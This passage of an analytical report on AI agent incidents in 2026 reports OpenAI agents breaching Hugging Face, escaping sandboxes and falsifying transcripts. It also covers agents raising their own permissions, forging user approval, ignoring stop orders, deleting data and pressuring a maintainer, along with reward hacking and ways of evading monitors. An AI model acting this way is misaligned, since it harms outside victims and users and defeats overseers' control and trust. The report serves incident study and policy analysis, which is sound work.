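On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users and were already exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, agents obtained confidential information from one of the company's production servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on it. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several clusters of Hugging Face's computers.

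The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, according to the company's timeline as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. The company recovered roughly 17,600 separate actions. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. All eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning. Nobody has explained why, though the investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Most of the danger had therefore passed by the time the company locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

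Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts through its security alerts. The company then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on its own machines. This is awkward for a policy that relies on safeguards in commercial models, because the defenders were still subject to them when OpenAI had turned off such safeguards for the attackers.

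OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It discovered its role in the break-in after agents attacked its own research systems, gained administrator control of a cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. An alert on 19 July led responders to files containing Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

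The agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems, but the known damage was limited. They ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took some internal data and many credentials. One agent proposed a change to the company's private code, but nobody accepted it. Hugging Face found no tampering with its published software or with the public models and datasets it hosts. When it disclosed the intrusion, it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. The agents also took over a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored files in somebody's account at another company.

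To clean up, Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing alone for its investigation. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

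### Cases at other organisations, and at OpenAI again

OpenAI's agents had already misused Hugging Face before the July attack. On 26 May, agents in a separate research run found six exposed user credentials and used them to create a repository and run a small program on the site. These agents had controlled internet access, so they could do this without breaking out of anything. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

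Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model were involved, in misconfigured evaluations going back to April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. The breaches were much smaller than the one at Hugging Face, but in both cases a faulty boundary around a security test let agents affect outside organisations.

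AISI's July evaluations are more informative about what agents are inclined to do. AISI gave the agents internet access deliberately, so those that went outside the limits of the test were not exploiting a gap it had overlooked. AISI also reported how many runs it had checked, which gives a rate of about one run in twelve. The known total for the Hugging Face attack is larger, but nobody has published a comparable rate. AISI's rate comes from security tests, and the rate for handling invoices or booking travel could be far lower.

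On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI noticed and stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press reported the same month that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. Querying a chatbot is trivial compared with breaking into a company, but the timing is more troubling, because less than four weeks earlier OpenAI had described the new layers of network protection it was adding around its research systems.

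### Neither a contrived evaluation nor a deployment incident

These events do not fit the usual categories of evidence. They began in tests or training runs, as contrived evaluations do, but in a contrived evaluation the researchers build the temptation and make sure the victim is fictional. OpenAI did not write Hugging Face into the test, and both the impossible tasks and the way out were accidents. Summerfield and colleagues objected that the story in the blackmail experiment ruled out every other way to reach the goal. That objection applies only in part here, because OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents a goal they could not reach legitimately, but nobody had steered them towards a particular crime.

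The July runs were tests, not ordinary work for customers or staff. The agents' task was hacking, OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards, and the model behind most of the attack was a prototype that no customer could use. OpenAI reports that when it later gave agents the instructions and software that its customers' coding agents have, their tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. If this preliminary result from OpenAI's own test holds up, attacks like the one on Hugging Face should be far rarer at companies using OpenAI's coding agents than the July runs suggest.

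Hugging Face, however, had not agreed to take part in the experiment, and its losses would have been the same if a customer's agent had caused them. The incident matters to regulators and insurers because it shows that an AI company can harm others before it has sold anyone the model responsible.

### Four explanations of the Hugging Face attack

Kapoor and Narayanan treat the attack mainly as a security failure that known safeguards would have prevented. Much of OpenAI's evidence supports them. The agents shared one password, and the service they all used gave them an indirect route to the internet. OpenAI's remedies are mostly familiar ones, such as restricting access, separating systems and adding independent layers of defence. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because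 OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight, and they might do less well against behaviour nobody has seen yet.

The security explanation fits less well with the agents' discovery of several flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's vendor had known about. Fixing every known problem would not have kept the agents in. But sound security doesn't depend on finding every flaw. If the package service had held its own copies of the software and had no internet connection, the agents would have gained much less by taking control of it.

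A harsher version of this explanation is that OpenAI was negligent. The best evidence is how the company responded to warnings, more than the state of its defences beforehand. Staff had seen the message board in May and again in June, and responders knew by 5 July that the package service was compromised. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later. A longer pause would have delayed an internal measurement but inconvenienced no customers. Anthropic's breaches suggest that OpenAI was not the only careless developer. That makes the carelessness a bigger problem for the normal-technology view, which depends on companies in general taking precautions.

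The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a different way to think about such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and where trouble spreads too quickly for people to step in. Each failure may be minor, and an extra safety device can make matters worse because it can interact with the other parts too. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. His use of the word is much less comforting than Narayanan and Kapoor's, since he thought society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

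The Hugging Face attack has several features of a normal accident. OpenAI had set up the package service partly to keep agents away from the public internet, but the agents got out through it. Impossible tasks, a very persistent model, a shared service and a mistaken belief about the scorer together caused what none of them would have caused alone. OpenAI describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". But Perrow's theory also requires events to move too fast for people to intervene. That was true at Hugging Face, where the agents needed only hours, but people at OpenAI had weeks. They looked into the problem twice and let the work continue both times. The theory therefore explains how the failures combined but doesn't show that the accident was unavoidable.

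Many safety researchers see the attack as a failure of alignment, and the strongest evidence for this comes from training. OpenAI found that the research model had been rewarded for similar behaviour. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer system became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. This evidence comes from OpenAI alone, because the outside investigators did not cover training, but a company has little reason to invent such a finding about its own methods.

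The incidents involved more than one model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents running on a third model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but with different later training, used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package service. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the episode a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot".

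The alignment failure here was narrower than many people fear. The agents were trying to pass a test, and used another company's computers to do so. They did not act to avoid being switched off, as the shutdown experiments might have suggested they would. Some volunteered for experiments that would end their own runs, and OpenAI does not report that any copied their own weights. Many might not have looked for a way to cheat if they had been allowed to report that a task was impossible and OpenAI had rewarded them for saying so truthfully.

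There is good evidence both that poor security let the agents get out and that training led them to try, so the security and alignment explanations are compatible. What agents try to do determines how good the safeguards have to be. The alignment question therefore matters even if, as someone who prefers control to alignment can argue, good safeguards should hold whatever an agent is trying to do. Ordinary safeguards are enough for an agent that gives up when it is blocked. But OpenAI had more than a thousand agents that shared their discoveries and kept trying for days, and it now warns that such a group may find and exploit even a single mistake in an otherwise perfect configuration.

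AISI's runs support the same conclusion. Some of its agents acted against real people, and because they had permission to use the internet, this was not a failure of isolation. A developer can keep its own tests offline, but an agent that books travel or answers email has to be online, so the customer using it must rely much more on what it is inclined to do.

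## The record of agents in everyday use

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected OpenClaw to her main email inbox. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting messages anyway. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots Yue posted of herself pleading with the agent and ordering it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

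TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. The entry for Summer Yue in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, describes only an attempt to delete them.

### Errors, lost instructions and disobedience

Yue suspects that her inbox was too big. When a session outgrows the amount of text a model can handle at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called context compaction. The summary probably omitted her instruction to wait. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, though she acknowledged that she might have missed something.

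A lost instruction would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it carried on. Yue's orders to stop came after the deletions began, so the earlier compaction cannot have removed them. The agent may have read the orders and continued, or it may not have read new messages until it had finished a batch, which would be a fault in OpenClaw's design. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, reports that the agent later acknowledged violating her instructions. That acknowledgement does not show which of these happened, because a model can produce a plausible confession whatever caused the mistake.

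Another case at Meta, which became public in March, was mainly an error. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. The advice was wrong, and by following it an employee exposed a large amount of data to engineers not authorised to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*.

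The best-documented case of an agent pursuing a goal too far involves matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An agent proposed a change to the code, and Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which had not explicitly called for anything like this. As in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the agent put pressure on a person who stood in its way, but nobody had designed this situation to elicit that behavior.

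Clearer disobedience appears in smaller cases, most of which rest on a single user's screenshot. OpenAI's coding agent Codex noted in its reasoning that it was in read-only mode, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. An agent that had lost access to the chat service Discord took over another agent's account and kept posting. Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and claimed the user had sent the message. This last case is worrying for anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard, because an agent that can forge approval can bypass that safeguard.

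### Counting incidents from users' posts

With AISI funding, Shaffer Shane and colleagues examined whether behaviour seen in experiments also occurs in ordinary use. Their headline figure covers covert scheming and a broader category of "scheming-related" behaviour. This category includes behaviour that resembles scheming or might lead to it, such as open disobedience.

The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X, dated between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI together with a term suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event and removing experiments left 698 incidents.

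A score of 5 means that a post contains clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour and that scheming is a more likely explanation than an ordinary mistake, though the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 and only 30 scored 7 or more. The matplotlib case was the only one to score 8, and none scored 9.

Two experts rated 52 of the posts to check Claude's scoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the experts scored 0.70 against each other, and Claude scored 0.77 against their consensus. Claude was therefore about as reliable as another expert would have been, but this agreement does not show that the screenshots are genuine.

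Most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse, but there were exceptions. Claude Code deleted a company's production systems, which held two and a half years of students' work. A Google coding agent, asked to clear a cache, wiped a user's entire drive, including years of photographs. Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon used internally, decided to delete and rebuild an environment and caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business.

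The more severe cases are also the hardest to attribute to scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that misread instructions or a failure to foresee consequences may explain the deletions and the outage better than scheming does. The damage an agent did seems to have depended more on what its owner had connected it to than on whether it was disobeying. An agent with the same faults and access to a power station could do far more harm, so the mild record so far is weak evidence that agents with wider access would be safe.

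Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 during the study, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3. The centre's Loss of Control Observatory has continued the count and had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by August, according to Eastern Eye, a British newspaper. In one, an Australian's OpenClaw agent removed another gym member from the waiting list for a popular class to give its user the place. The agent apologised but could not put the other member back.

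OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the observatory counted over 300 incidents in July, nearly double June's total. The rise is steep partly because June's total was low. If the observatory still counts in the same way, July's total is close to the 319 it found in February and March, and the total must have roughly halved in between. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face also became public in July, which probably made people more willing to post about their own agents. The Russian magazine Profil's *"Loss of Control" over AI* adds that the share of serious incidents is growing, which would matter more than the total if it is confirmed.

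### Databases and developers' disclosures

News-based databases are larger but less informative about agents. The AI Incident Database held 1,140 incidents in mid-2025 (Anti-Corruption Report, *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*). It added about a hundred more between August and October, many of them scams, deepfakes and disinformation campaigns (Atherton 2025). According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies the database's entries, about half involve systems that generate images, video or voices. A rise in the total could therefore come entirely from deepfakes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found that the database included only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected.

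The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a mostly automated monitor that groups news articles about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Even so, it will miss most of what the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was looking for, because newspapers are unlikely to report incidents such as an agent writing a file it shouldn't have.

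METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller and more selective. By June 2026 it listed 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR took 18 from its own tests and 24 from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's safety reports on its models. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR believes most of the public cases happened in real use. METR grades each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception.

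Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This suggests that agents can be controlled, provided that companies do the monitoring. The finding may soon be out of date, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcripts during the tests in July.

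Anthropic supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, but this doesn't necessarily mean that its models misbehave more than others. Such a catalogue will mostly contain cases from companies that look carefully and publish what they find, and none from companies that do neither.

### Agents linked to China

Two reports from late 2026 concern agents linked to China and unauthorised access, but neither is clearly a deployment incident. In one, Amazon described a campaign in which agents running on Artex, an open-source tool for testing security, stole access keys for AI services and used them to pay for more theft. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that human attackers chose the targets and set the rules. Amazon attributes the activity, with moderate confidence, to groups connected to China. The agents did what their operators wanted, so this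 was misuse, but it shows that agents can help fund their own operation, one of the skills Cotra worries about.

The other report describes more than a dozen agents in Tencent's cloud, presumably running on Chinese models. Between 28 September and 8 October they made about 2,800 attempts to get into Amap, a mapping service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba. When the agents ran into Amap's defences, they looked for ways around them, according to Inc. Russia. They seem to have wanted answers to questions such as which entrance to use at a site. There was no sign that they reached closed systems. Nobody outside has established who was running them or whether the model was still being tested, so the episode may belong with developers' own incidents rather than everyday use.

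### How reports can rise while agents improve

None of these records includes the total number of tasks that people gave to agents, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. The number of reported incidents is the product of the number of tasks, the share in which an agent does something unauthorised, and the share of those acts that somebody notices and reports. The invented figures below show how much the results can differ.

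| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to agents | 10 million | 60 million |
| Unauthorised acts per million tasks | 40 | 20 |
| Unauthorised acts | 400 | 1,200 |
| Share that users report | 10% | 15% |
| Reported incidents | 40 | 180 |

Reports have risen by a factor of 4.5, although the risk per task has halved. Society is still worse off in one respect, because the number of unauthorised acts has tripled. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a task needs to know the risk per task, while an insurer or regulator also needs to know the total number of unauthorised acts.

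The same reasoning applies to the 4.9-fold rise in incidents the observatory recorded. If the 1.7-fold rise in filtered posts measures how much more willing people became to report incidents, a factor of about 2.9 remains to be explained. If people also gave agents 2.9 times as much work at the end of the study as at the beginning, the rate of incidents per task did not change. Growth on that scale is plausible, since OpenClaw only came out in November 2025, but the study has no figures on how much people used agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they cannot tell whether models became more inclined to misbehave.

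Reporting is also uneven. Users of X are disproportionately technology professionals, so coding agents are probably over-represented and agents in hospitals or schools under-represented. Confidentiality prevents many developers from publishing transcripts, and a company whose agent has deleted a customer's records has commercial reasons to keep quiet. But dramatic screenshots attract attention, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number is almost certainly higher than their count.

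The largest gap in this record is undetected acts. A user can report that an agent deleted their inbox, but may have nothing to report if it reads a file without permission and without changing anything. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what agents can do.

Developers could fill part of this gap. If a company published how many actions its monitors had checked and how many they had flagged, outsiders could compare the rate for ordinary work with AISI's rate of one run in twelve for security tests. The company's rate would still exclude anything its monitors missed, and companies would have to agree on what to flag before anyone could compare their rates.

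### What nobody has found

The sources here contain no case of a deployed model that copied itself elsewhere and kept running beyond its operator's control. They also contain no cases of several other events that critics fear, though they include milder versions of some.

| Not found in everyday use | Nearest case |
|---|---|
| A model that copied out its weights and kept running | An agent that started a second agent through its operator's own deployment system, without approval |
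| An agent that disabled its monitors or erased its logs | Agents that lied to users about what they had done |
| An agent that withstood a determined effort to shut it down | Yue's agent, which ignored her messages until she reached the computer |
| Covert scheming that caused a catastrophe | The agent that attacked matplotlib's maintainer in public |

Reuters journalists reached a similar conclusion about China. They examined more than 200 documents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry. Their article in The Straits Times, *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, reports no evidence of Chinese agents independently escaping to the wider internet or evading shutdown. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, cautioned that such incidents might not become public in China.

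These searches would probably have caught a spectacular failure in front of a user who posts on X, but they were poorly suited to catching a hidden copy of a model. The observatory depends on somebody seeing an agent misbehave and sharing a picture of it, and a model running on a stolen or rented computer would have no user to do so. METR relied mostly on what companies chose to disclose, and says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or failed to notice.

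METR's assessment gives a separate reason to think that no such copy was running in early 2026. It judged that some incidents approached the severity needed to set up a minimal rogue deployment, meaning agents running without authorisation, but that the agents it had observed were far from able to keep one running against a serious effort to shut it down. That assessment covers models from before the summer, and AISI's later results on breaking into networks make it less safe to apply to newer ones.

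A proper search for runaway models would start with developers' records of data leaving the machines that hold model weights, and with cloud companies' records of customers nobody can identify. Amazon's investigation suggests that decoys could also help. Amazon set up decoys that looked like AI services, and it learned how the key thieves worked when their agents sent the decoys requests that included their working notes. A runaway model that needed computing power might also send requests to such decoys.

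## How companies, governments and users responded

The normal-technology view depends on people correcting agents' misbehaviour in time, so how institutions responded to the incidents of 2026 is evidence for or against it. An attack on an outside company fits both sides' predictions. It would favour the normal-technology view if the developer caught the attack within hours and changed its methods, and the law then made its competitors do the same, but it would favour the critics if the developer found out months later and carried on as before.

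The comparison is more exact if it records how long it took someone to detect the activity and to trace it to a particular developer's agents, whether the developer halted it, whether safeguards changed, and whether binding rules followed. Any standard for response speed should account for how fast agents work. At Hugging Face they needed only hours, so if a developer takes a week to notice, the outcome depends on the victim's response.

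### Detection and attribution

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. Once the two companies compared their findings, they quickly identified the source, partly because Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

Nine days understates the delay, because there were earlier warning signs. On 13 May an agent in an OpenAI training run used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. Staff noticed agents on the internet without permission around 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI recognised that its agents had attacked another company. The margin of safety in July was also thin. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the secrets agents read on OpenAI's own systems included sensor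 credentials from its cybersecurity monitoring tool.

Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly checked why the earlier signs led to no effective response. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what staff saw in May and June and what they did after 13 July comes from OpenAI itself.

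In other cases, recognition took much longer.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected it by 13 July |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | July | Public disclosure on 30 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | Email to the government on 10 September |
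| US visa forms | May and August | By early October | Notice to the State Department on 8 October |

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three breaches, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The breaches involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The institute points out that none of the tests at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI had real-time monitoring.

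The response was worse in the Medicare case, in which an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of this two months later and took about another month to tell the government. Even then, it wrote to a general address at a government agency, and the message took several more days to reach the national cyber security centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's. Some of the delay was therefore the government's. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports delays in Canberra, based on emails and texts. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to Australian parliamentarians in October, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines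 updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

In the visa case, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the model then found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

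CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Most of those organisations presumably had not known about the activity, or had not known whose agents were responsible.

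### Halting the activity

OpenAI responded far better after 20 July than before. Within hours, staff had disabled 311 repositories that agents were using to pass messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported shutting down every workload running on the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still running at low traffic. OpenAI needed more than a week to find every copy it was running, even though it owned all the machines.

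Several wider pauses followed:

- In August OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
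- In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got past a network filter. It resumed after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.
- OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

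These steps required some sacrifice, and a developer that cared only about speed would not have taken them. But they were brief, and the developers decided for themselves when to start again. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market by 19 November. That was less than eight weeks after news of the shelving. OpenAI may well have fixed the fault in that time, but an outsider would need test results for both models to know.

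### Changes to safeguards

Of OpenAI's changes, a new deadline bears most directly on its failure in June. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When an alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This makes stopping the default, which it was not when the staff on call let the test continue on 27 June.

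OpenAI's monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and the company accepted that increase within a month of disclosing the attack.

It is less certain whether the new defences work. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

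In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Because the review took place earlier, the finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement about October. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this. The normal-technology authors hope companies will find and repair their own flaws, but it would be more reassuring if someone else had confirmed these repairs.

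### Voluntary promises and binding rules

Governments reacted quickly in public. By 6 August, a US House subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. Far less of what followed was binding on developers.

| Step | Force in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| White House accord, September | Voluntary |
| Federal agencies' practices for handling incidents, October | Voluntary |
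| White House demand for incident reports, October | Called an obligation, with no stated penalty |
| FTC demands for documents, October | Binding, but only on handing over evidence |
| California's lawsuit, November | Could bind OpenAI if the state wins |
| Australia's regulator and reporting duty, November | Planned, with a bill due in 2027 |
| California's emergency shutdown power, November | Recommended to legislators |

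Under the White House accord, six technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump called it "morally binding", but KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes it as nonbinding. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, Trump's new AI task force said companies had to report such incidents as a matter of national security. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the statement did not specify how the government would enforce the requirement.

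A week later the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Officials were still working on the reporting standards in mid-November. The task force has until early February 2027 to send the president its recommendations.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and that the agency also intended to question senior executives under oath. Axios had reported in September that the inquiry began before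 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

California already required developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that a panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom wants to cut the deadline to 48 hours and let officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The panel also wants developers to prove that they can shut their models down. Legislators could not introduce bills on these proposals until 7 December.

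Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the country would require AI companies to report breaches and would set up a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. But the recommendation he accepted says only that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a mandatory reporting law, and acknowledged that notifying anyone was still voluntary.

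The EU had binding rules on AI before the incidents happened. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. But just as the incidents came to light, legislators were delaying the Act's duties for high-risk uses. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

A federal law in the United States would be harder to enact. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but Trump opposes binding regulation and could veto it. Even after their large gains in November, the Democrats would need about 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override him. Wiblin is campaigning for such a law, and he thinks narrower measures, such as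 mandatory incident reports to Congress, might attract that much support. He reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

Governments responded quickly by the standards of technology policy. Several had drafted or promised rules within five months, while Narayanan counts a decade or more for social media. But promised rules do not yet restrain agents, and a developer that ignored every new request made of it in 2026 would have broken few laws.

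### Adoption outside the laboratories

Businesses continued to adopt AI at a moderate pace. The share of American firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same US Census Bureau survey question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share kept rising in a straight line, it would take nearly five more years to reach half.

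McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This roughly matches the slow diffusion that the normal-technology authors predict. The report appeared in August, probably too soon to show whether the July attack had made customers more cautious.

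### Agents that never reach a customer

These figures do not address the critics' strongest objection, that developers run their most capable agents themselves before anyone else can. A hospital or bank that is slow to adopt AI limits what agents can do inside it but has no influence on an agent that OpenAI is training. Cotra had raised a similar worry in 2025 about companies' use of AI in their own research. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, yet its agents still affected outsiders.

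Developers also have reasons to run agents internally with fewer safeguards than customers get, as OpenAI did to measure its agents' full hacking ability. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes protections while it trains and experiments with models, and that the models it is developing are drastically more advanced than those on the market. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, the most capable and least restricted agents are the ones furthest from customers, insurers and regulators.

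Deciding not to release a model does not address this problem. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra kept the model from customers but did not in itself stop the company from running it. Newsom's panel seems to have recognized this gap, since it recommends that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development and that the government be able to limit the use of AI to design AI.

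Internal use makes a model easier to control in one respect, because a company that holds every copy can switch them all off. OpenAI did this with the research model in July, except for one version it overlooked. Withdrawing an agent is much harder once thousands of customers depend on it. Holding every copy only helps if the company notices a problem in time and is willing to act, and OpenAI met neither condition in May and June.

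### Liability and organisational standards

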